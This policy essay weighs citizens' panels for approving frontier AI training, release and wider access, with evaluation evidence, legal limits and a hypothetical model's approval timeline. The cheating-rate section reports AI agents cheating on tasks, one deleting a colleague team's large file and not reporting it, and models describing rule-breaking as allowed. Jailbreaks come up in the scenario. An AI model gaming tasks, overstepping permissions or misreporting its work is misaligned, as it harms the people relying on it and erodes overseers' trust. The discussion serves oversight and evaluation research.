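Before training, there is no model to test, so panel members can only decide how much uncertainty to accept. Before release, experts can tell them far more, but the members also depend more on the experts being right. If testers disagree about whether a model could guide an attack on a power grid, a panel has no good way to settle the question by discussion.

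Evidence about actual users is easier for lay people to understand. A panel member who could not check a hacking test might still have sensible views on whether an AI agent should move money without asking. But wider access can raise hard technical questions too, as the dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak showed. Only testers could have determined what the jailbreak did, but a panel could have asked afterwards whether the Commerce Department's reasons met a standard the panel had set beforehand.

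### What a panel could do with a cheating rate

A safety finding usually raises both kinds of question. In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, published the share of runs in which AI agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

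Faisal also describes one of the incidents. An agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Panel members could easily discuss how serious that is, whether it would matter more in a hospital than in a software company, and how much of it to tolerate. If a company gave its agents 10,000 tasks a day and the test rates held in real use, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat on about 80 of them and Gemini 4 Neon on about 800.

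Experts should judge whether the test rates would hold in real use and what counts as cheating. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Britain's AI Security Institute defined cheating in its hacking tests as taking a shortcut to the goal by going outside the task's scope or breaking an explicit rule. When the institute asked models about what they had done, the models called their cheating wrong less than half the time. They often described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. If the rules were unclear, the test's design might partly explain a high rate.

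*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that testers usually rely on people or other AI models to spot cheating by AI agents, and that both can be unreliable. The benchmark includes known loopholes in its tasks so that a computer can detect when an agent uses one. A panel could not tell on its own whether a developer's figures came from a method like this or from an unreliable judge.

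Experts would also have to explain which differences between models could be due to chance. The AI Security Institute tested each model 475 times and found cheating rates of 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Chance could easily produce that difference, which is about 54 runs compared with 60. Gray Swan's rate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 4.1 per cent, but according to Faisal the margin of error was 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

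Once members understand the margin of error, they must decide whether the developer or the public should bear the consequences of that uncertainty, which is another question of values. Suppose a panel decided in advance that agents working unattended must cheat less than 5 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 would pass if judged by its measured rate but fail if judged by the upper end of its range. Statisticians can calculate the range, but they have no special authority to decide who should bear the uncertainty.

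Panel members might also want to know about the tester's interests. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps its test questions secret to prevent them from ending up in training data, so a panel could read them only if Gray Swan shared them in confidence.

### Who chooses the experts

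The more a panel depends on experts, the more power belongs to whoever chooses them. Petit and Oleart (2026) argue in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that organisers used this power to steer two panels towards existing policy and the interests of large technology companies. The first, a European Commission panel of 150 citizens from across the EU, made 23 recommendations on virtual worlds in 2023. The second, a Belgian government panel of 60 citizens, agreed on nine key messages about AI in 2024. Each panel met over three weekends.

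According to Petit and Oleart, the Commission began steering the citizens' panel when it set the question. It asked what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", which left no room to ask whether anyone should develop them. Officials would limit an approval panel in the same way if they asked it only for the conditions of a model's release, so the question would also have to let the panel refuse.

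Petit and Oleart also object to what the members heard. Organisers of the virtual worlds panel showed a promotional video by the carmaker Renault without a critical view to balance it. An improv comedy troupe answered members' questions alongside the experts. At the Belgian panel, a moderator cut off a member who was asking why the discussion of AI in war had left out Israel. The most serious allegation is that the Belgian organisers changed the speakers for the final weekend to "re-balance" the members' critical view of AI.

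Petit and Oleart attended every session of both panels, so their account of what happened is credible, although they could follow only the French-speaking working groups in Belgium. Their evidence that the steering changed the results is weaker. They had no similar panel with different speakers for comparison, and citizens might have favoured investment in technology anyway. The Belgian members' final texts still mentioned concerns about AI's risks 14 times.

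The same worry applies, less strongly, to the Swiss assembly. The lead expert was a professor at the EPFL AI Center, which organised and helped to pay for the event, and one of the proposals was for lasting public funding for AI research at EPFL and other institutions. A separate association ran the discussions, and members also heard from two national politicians and another outside speaker. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which is somewhat reassuring, but people new to a subject may not notice a missing point of view.

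Hearing opposing experts may help a panel less than people hope, though courts rely on it. In a 2008 experiment by the psychologists Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera, mock jurors read a trial transcript in which an expert's research was either sound or flawed. Testimony from an opposing expert did not help them tell the difference, but made them more sceptical of expert testimony in general. A panel that heard Anthropic's engineers contradict the government's might similarly end up trusting neither. It would probably do better if the two sides first wrote down where they agreed and which test would settle the rest, and an independent tester then ran that test.

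Others would let the panel call its own witnesses. This would have helped in the virtual worlds panel, where members could submit questions but got short answers only at the end of the first weekend, after they had begun drafting. But members can ask only for what they know is missing. The Austrian group that approved the job-scoring software could request any explanation, but it mostly chose those about data and didn't see the weights, which had changed other people's minds. A panel could call its own witnesses and still be required to hear certain evidence, including the strongest case for refusing approval.

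Outsiders can also check the briefings. For the Stanford forum on AI agents, non-profit organisations and academics vetted the material for balance and accuracy, which mattered because AI companies were involved. Nobody has tested how much difference the vetting made.

To test directly whether the choice of experts steers a panel, organisers could split it at random, give each half different experts and compare the votes. Most assemblies are too small for this. With 20 members in each half, the results would have to differ by more than 30 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation, and with 100 in each half, by about 14. The real thresholds would be higher because people who discuss a question together tend to influence one another. Stanford's exercises are large enough, so researchers could run such a test on a realistic safety report before any government gave a panel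 binding power.

### Secret and dangerous evidence

A panel may also need evidence that it cannot safely see. Some would be commercially secret, such as how a developer trained its model, and some would be classified, such as the American government's hacking benchmark. The hardest evidence to handle is dangerous in itself, such as a working jailbreak or the missing step in a recipe for a pathogen. Confidentiality agreements could protect most commercial secrets, but a dangerous detail can do harm if even one of 40 members passes it on.

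Security clearance would let members see classified results, but no known citizens' panel on AI has tried it. Background checks can take months, so organisers would have to recruit members long before a developer applied. The checks would also undermine random selection, because they tend to be hardest on people with foreign relatives, large debts or criminal records, and others would refuse to take part. If a fifth of those selected failed the checks or refused them, the panel would resemble the population less, and the government would have had a say in who sat on it.

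American court rules for cases with classified evidence do not require jurors to have a security clearance. Under a 1980 law, the judge can replace secret details with a summary if the defendant can still make substantially the same defence. A release panel could use a similar rule. A reviewer with a security clearance who works for neither the developer nor the government would write the summary.

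Members often would not need the secret details. To decide whether the risk from a jailbreak is acceptable, they need to know that it works, how much skill it takes and what it lets someone do, but not the wording of the prompt. The arrangement fails when experts disagree about the secret part itself, such as whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen would work, because members would then be voting on whether to believe the reviewer.

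## Ways to divide approval across the three points

A government can divide decisions about a model among different bodies. Experts could approve training plans while citizens vote on the riskiest releases, or citizens could set limits each year for officials to apply.

### A regulator at every stage

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) describes a scheme in which an expert regulator decides throughout. The scheme borrows from how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs, and would cover every model whose developer planned to use more than 10^26 FLOP for training, including fine-tuning. For most of these models, a board of independent machine-learning experts and senior inspectors would rule on the developer's evidence at each stage.

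| Stage | Evidence | Regulator's decision | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The planned compute | Whether the scheme applies | While the design is still rough |
| Training application | Design, data, timetable, forecast abilities, safety and security measures | Whether training may start | Before training |
| Training | Tests of unfinished versions | Whether to continue, tighten security or pause | At intervals over several months |
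| Release | Results of experiments agreed in advance | Whether the developer may release the model, and on what conditions | After training |
| Use | New behaviour that appears after release | Whether to recall the model | As long as people use it |

The developer would have to forecast the model's test scores at several points in training, with a range around each forecast. If its forecasts were too high, it would pay for security it did not need, and if they were too low, the board could pause the run. Salvador gives the example of a model that matches the best existing ones a third of the way through training and still has a lot of improvement to come.

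While the model was training, the regulator and the developer would write a list of requirements for release and plan experiments to check each one. The FAA's lists are very specific. For example, emergency lights must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing, and the Airbus A380 had to meet 32 special conditions on top of the standard rules. Nobody has a comparable list for frontier models. Salvador warns that very specific requirements can miss important dangers and give a false sense of safety, and suggests that early lists rely more on broad principles.

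Salvador's scheme has no lay body, though it would invite public comments on the release requirements. A citizens' panel would fit well there, because it could say how much risk to accept before anyone had seen the results. Salvador expected each developer to release a new generation of models every one or two years, but OpenAI and Anthropic each had several major releases in 2026, so the timetable is now out of date.

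### A global assembly on the pace of development

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI models to improve more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. Landemore and Tang replied on September 23 that this agreement would not stop the race, because the American and Chinese governments each fear that the other would gain if it held back. Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly, representing humanity's diversity, to help slow development.

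The AI race has been compared to a stag hunt, a game theory scenario named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but each could catch a hare alone. All of them prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only after losing trust in the others. In the AI race, the stag stands for a pace slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare stands for a temporary lead.

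Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of five developers, racing ahead is worth 4, and slowing down while someone else races is worth nothing. A developer expects to gain by slowing down only if it thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that all four others will too. If the others choose independently, it has to be about 80 per cent sure that each one will slow down. Better information could therefore slow the race without forcing anyone.

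Landemore and Tang say that this takes verification and a witness every side believes. Outside evaluators could do the verification, but the companies engage them and set the risk thresholds they apply, so their reports would not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. A randomly selected assembly might be more credible because no company or government would have picked its members, but it would still depend on the same evaluators for its facts. It is also better suited to a general decision about the pace of training than to a vote on one company's model.

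The plan would fail if one side preferred winning to a shared slowdown. The race would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the others do. There is evidence of both preferences. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. But President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, 2026).

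### Quick consultation before slow deliberation

A global assembly would take a long time to organise even if governments wanted one. To deal with this delay, Landemore suggested in August three kinds of consultation that would move at different speeds. In the first, chatbots would ask people around the world what they want AI to do and what it should never do, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft charter within months. In the second, participants would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct it. The third would start with local and national assemblies, and referendums where possible, followed by a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

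Companies can already question people this quickly. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. Meta's 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality is a precedent for the second stage. It brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online groups. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that AI tools for summarising discussions let such exercises involve tens of thousands of people and still use small groups.

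Landemore acknowledges that speed has drawbacks. Chatbot users are not representative of humanity, and the models that summarise their answers may distort them. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with a survey of people in 88 countries. The values in the models' answers were often more extreme than those of the average respondent.

No court would enforce the charter, but Landemore expects countries that refused to take part to face other penalties, such as exclusion from joint safety research and from favourable supplies of chips. Losing those supplies would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most advanced chips.

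A national government could first hold a quick consultation to produce provisional risk limits for officials to apply. A citizens' panel would then correct those limits when it had time to meet.

### Where a citizens' panel could fit

The table sets out how a law might place a citizens' panel at each of the three points. The periods are suggestions.

| | Before a new scale of training | Before an exceptional release | Before much wider access |
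|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The yearly expiry of the last decision, or a plan to exceed its ceiling | A test result above a published limit, or a plan to publish the weights | Growth since the last approval, a new kind of user or weaker safeguards |
| Role of officials | Check each run against the panel's conditions | Clear ordinary releases | Suspend a model in an emergency |
| Expiry | 12 months | 6 months, or a substantial change to the model | 6 months, or the next trigger |
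| If the panel is late | The old ceiling stays | Vetted users only, and no publication of weights | Access stays as it is |
| Appeal | To the legislature | To a court on procedure, or to a new panel on new evidence | The same, with a faster hearing after a suspension |

Before training, the panel would set one ceiling on compute for all developers, along with conditions such as a level of security. It could take its time, since only a company that wanted to exceed the ceiling would be waiting for its vote. The decision would need to expire because, as methods improve, developers can train more capable models with the same amount of compute.

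A ceiling without an expiry date could also go unreviewed for too long. Salvador estimated in 2024 that training compute was growing more than fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, developers would reach a ceiling set at ten times the compute of the largest existing run in about 20 months.

At release, a published rule for which models go to a panel would keep officials from choosing which cases citizens see. Approval of a hosted model could lapse after six months, but nobody could enforce an expiry date on published weights. A court hearing an appeal could check whether the panel had seen the required evidence and followed the published limits. It should not replace the panel's view of acceptable risk with its own, or the developer would have little reason to take the panel's decision seriously.

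Officials most need the power to act alone at the wider access stage, since a panel cannot meet within hours. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that the panel set the limits of emergency action in advance. The panel might allow officials to suspend a model only on published grounds, and make every suspension lapse after 14 days unless the panel renewed it. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days and ended when the Commerce Secretary chose to lift them.

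*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues that randomly selected panels can reconvene quickly enough to keep up with the technology. That is plausible for a panel whose members already know the model, but less so for a new panel.

### When a panel runs out of time

The rule for missed deadlines can matter as much as the formal power to refuse. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out this weakness in a proposed American framework. Under the framework, CAISI, the government's testing centre, must evaluate each model before release, but the developer may go ahead if CAISI doesn't finish in time. The requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's staffing. (The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*.)

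Drug regulators once had a similar problem. A 1938 American law gave the FDA 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. Congress extended the deadline to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster.

If a panel misses its deadline for deciding on wider access, keeping access at its current level is a better default than automatic approval or refusal, because existing users lose nothing and the danger does not grow. Automatic approval would reward a developer for submitting evidence late, and automatic refusal would reward opponents for prolonging the discussion. The time limit should start only when the developer has supplied all the required evidence, and should pause whenever the panel is waiting for the developer's answer. The law should also cap any extension, because otherwise a panel could refuse a model by never voting.

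### One model over 13 months

A hypothetical model called Heron shows how the parts would work together. In month 1, an American company applies to train it with 2 × 10^27 FLOP. A citizens' panel has already set that year's ceiling at 5 × 10^27, so it doesn't need to vote again. The regulator checks the company's security and forecasts, then approves the run within 30 days.

Training starts in month 2. A third of the way through, Heron solves 55 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, above the company's forecast of 35 to 45 per cent. The regulator pauses the run for two weeks while the company revises its forecast and tightens security. Training ends in the middle of month 5. Because Heron now looks likely to need a vote, officials draw a panel of 40 people, who spend 20 hours learning how developers train and test models. Inspectors monitor the company's internal use of Heron.

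In month 6, independent testers report that Heron completes a simulated attack on a company network in four of ten attempts. The published limit is one in ten, so the case goes to the panel automatically. Its members study the evidence for 40 hours over months 6 and 7. They approve six months of hosted access for up to 1 million users with verified identities and forbid publication of the weights. They also let officials suspend any function that gives users a dangerous ability they could not get from another public model.

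Heron goes on sale at the start of month 8. In month 10 a researcher finds a jailbreak that makes it carry out most of the simulated attack. That afternoon an official turns off its ability to run code for everyone except vetted defenders. Testers reproduce the jailbreak in 30 of 50 attempts and find no other public model that can do the same.

On the tenth day of the suspension, the panel meets online for two days. It finds that the official stayed within the limits and renews the order until the company has a fix that withstands 3,000 varied attempts. The fix passes in month 11, and ordinary users can run code again.

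The company then asks to serve 10 million users and to let Heron work overnight without supervision. A new panel considers the request in months 12 and 13, because the first panel might want to defend its own approval. After reading the incident report and records of use, the new panel allows 5 million users for six months but refuses unsupervised work until the company has three more months of records.

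This arrangement would not have prevented the dangerous finding. Anyone who found the jailbreak during the first two months could have used it, though the company could have traced them more easily than anonymous users. Heron also reaches customers about ten weeks after training ends. Testing would have taken some of that time anyway, but even five extra weeks would matter to a company whose closest rivals are a few months behind.

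### Who may decide what risk is acceptable

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that decisions about the risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Voters can remove a government that makes a bad decision, but not the members of a panel, whose role ends once they have voted.

Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemocracyNext, argues in the Denizen podcast episode *Citizens Assemblies* that lobbyists have less to offer members chosen by lot, because those members cannot seek re-election and need no campaign money. On another podcast, *Scaling Laws*, Landemore (2026) argues that decisions about AI's purpose and limits should not be left solely to elected officials, experts and companies, a position that still leaves officials a share in the decision.

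The present arrangements are not very accountable either. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes a voluntary accord that AI company leaders signed at the White House in late September, and a standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up and funding. They modelled it on the body that regulates American stockbrokers, which a federal agency oversees, but no agency would oversee theirs.

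Austin also cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In the five polls that Hendrix collected, between 55 and 77 per cent said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. These figures suggest that American policy is out of line with public opinion, but they do not show that people would trust a panel of 40 strangers to decide for them.

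The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy on different grounds, for concentrating too much on sortition and deliberation instead of studying lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. Unlike a party, union or campaign group, a panel that disbands after its vote cannot campaign for its decision or make sure that officials carry it out.

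The committee's principle could still allow a binding panel, provided Parliament created it, defined its powers and could overrule it. To overrule the panel, a minister might have to publish reasons and win a vote in the Commons within 14 days. The minister would then be accountable for the result, and a company could not get a refusal overturned by private lobbying alone. A panel could also help with the first of the committee's ten gaps, the lack of a definition of acceptable risk, by recommending limits for Parliament to adopt.

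### Limits in American law

In the United States, Congress would have to act before a federal agency could require a panel's approval. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that no agency now has authority to restrict frontier AI in general. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in 2022 to strike down a climate rule, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it regulates a matter of great economic or political importance. Since 2024 courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of the law. A state could set up a panel without waiting for Congress, but Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June 2026 that a federal bill would stop states from strengthening their frontier safety laws.

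The First Amendment, which protects free speech, may also apply. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people write with it, but not its weights. A court might therefore treat release approval as a "prior restraint", a limit on speech before anyone has spoken. Such a scheme can be lawful if its standards are clear, decisions are prompt, developers can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal.

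A law that only required citizens to judge whether a model was acceptable would probably fail the first condition, so the panel would need published risk limits. The last condition is hard to reconcile with schemes that require a developer to prove its model is safe.

Courts are stricter when a rule targets the content of speech, and a test for instructions on making biological weapons might do that. The government would then have to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn. Mark and Scher find some encouragement in a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. They expect courts to accept the danger of biological weapons more readily than the danger of losing control of AI, which some judges may find too abstract.

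Administrative law also requires that decisions not be "arbitrary" or "capricious". An agency has to explain its decision from the evidence, so a vote alone would not be enough, and panel members or the regulator would have to write down the reasons. Changing the rules is slow. White House review can take up to 90 days, public comment usually takes 30 to 60, and a final review can take another 90, for a total of up to 240 days, not counting drafting.

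Congress can exempt an agency from these steps, and the agency can skip public comment if it has "good cause". Courts accepted this for a 2003 rule on pilots' licences that followed the September 11 attacks. But a district court blocked a rule requiring masks on public transport during the Covid-19 pandemic because the government had misused the exception.

Random selection may also conflict with the Appointments Clause, which requires the president, the courts or the heads of departments to appoint federal officers. People drawn by lottery for a single case might count as something like jurors, but members of a standing panel with power over a whole industry might count as officers. Congress could reduce this risk by having the Commerce Secretary formally adopt or publicly reject each verdict, though the panel would then have less power than a jury.

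### Developers who move abroad

A company could avoid training approval by building or renting computers in another country. Moving would be slow for the largest runs, which need enormous data centres, and the United States could refuse to export the chips. Release and scale-up approval are harder to escape because they can apply wherever the customers are. If Heron's developer trained it abroad, it would still need permission to sell access to Americans. But a refusal would not protect Americans from people who used the model elsewhere or from weights published overseas.

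Smaller countries have less to bargain with. The Commons committee is collecting evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when the country leads the G20 group of large economies.

One employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier* comments that "This works only if it is done internationally", and that doing it badly could make matters worse. That seems right for a ceiling on training. A country that adopted one alone could lose its developers to a country without one, and would then have no say over their security or their internal use of new models. But a jurisdiction with a large market could require approval for releases and wider access on its own, since most developers would rather meet its conditions than give up its customers.
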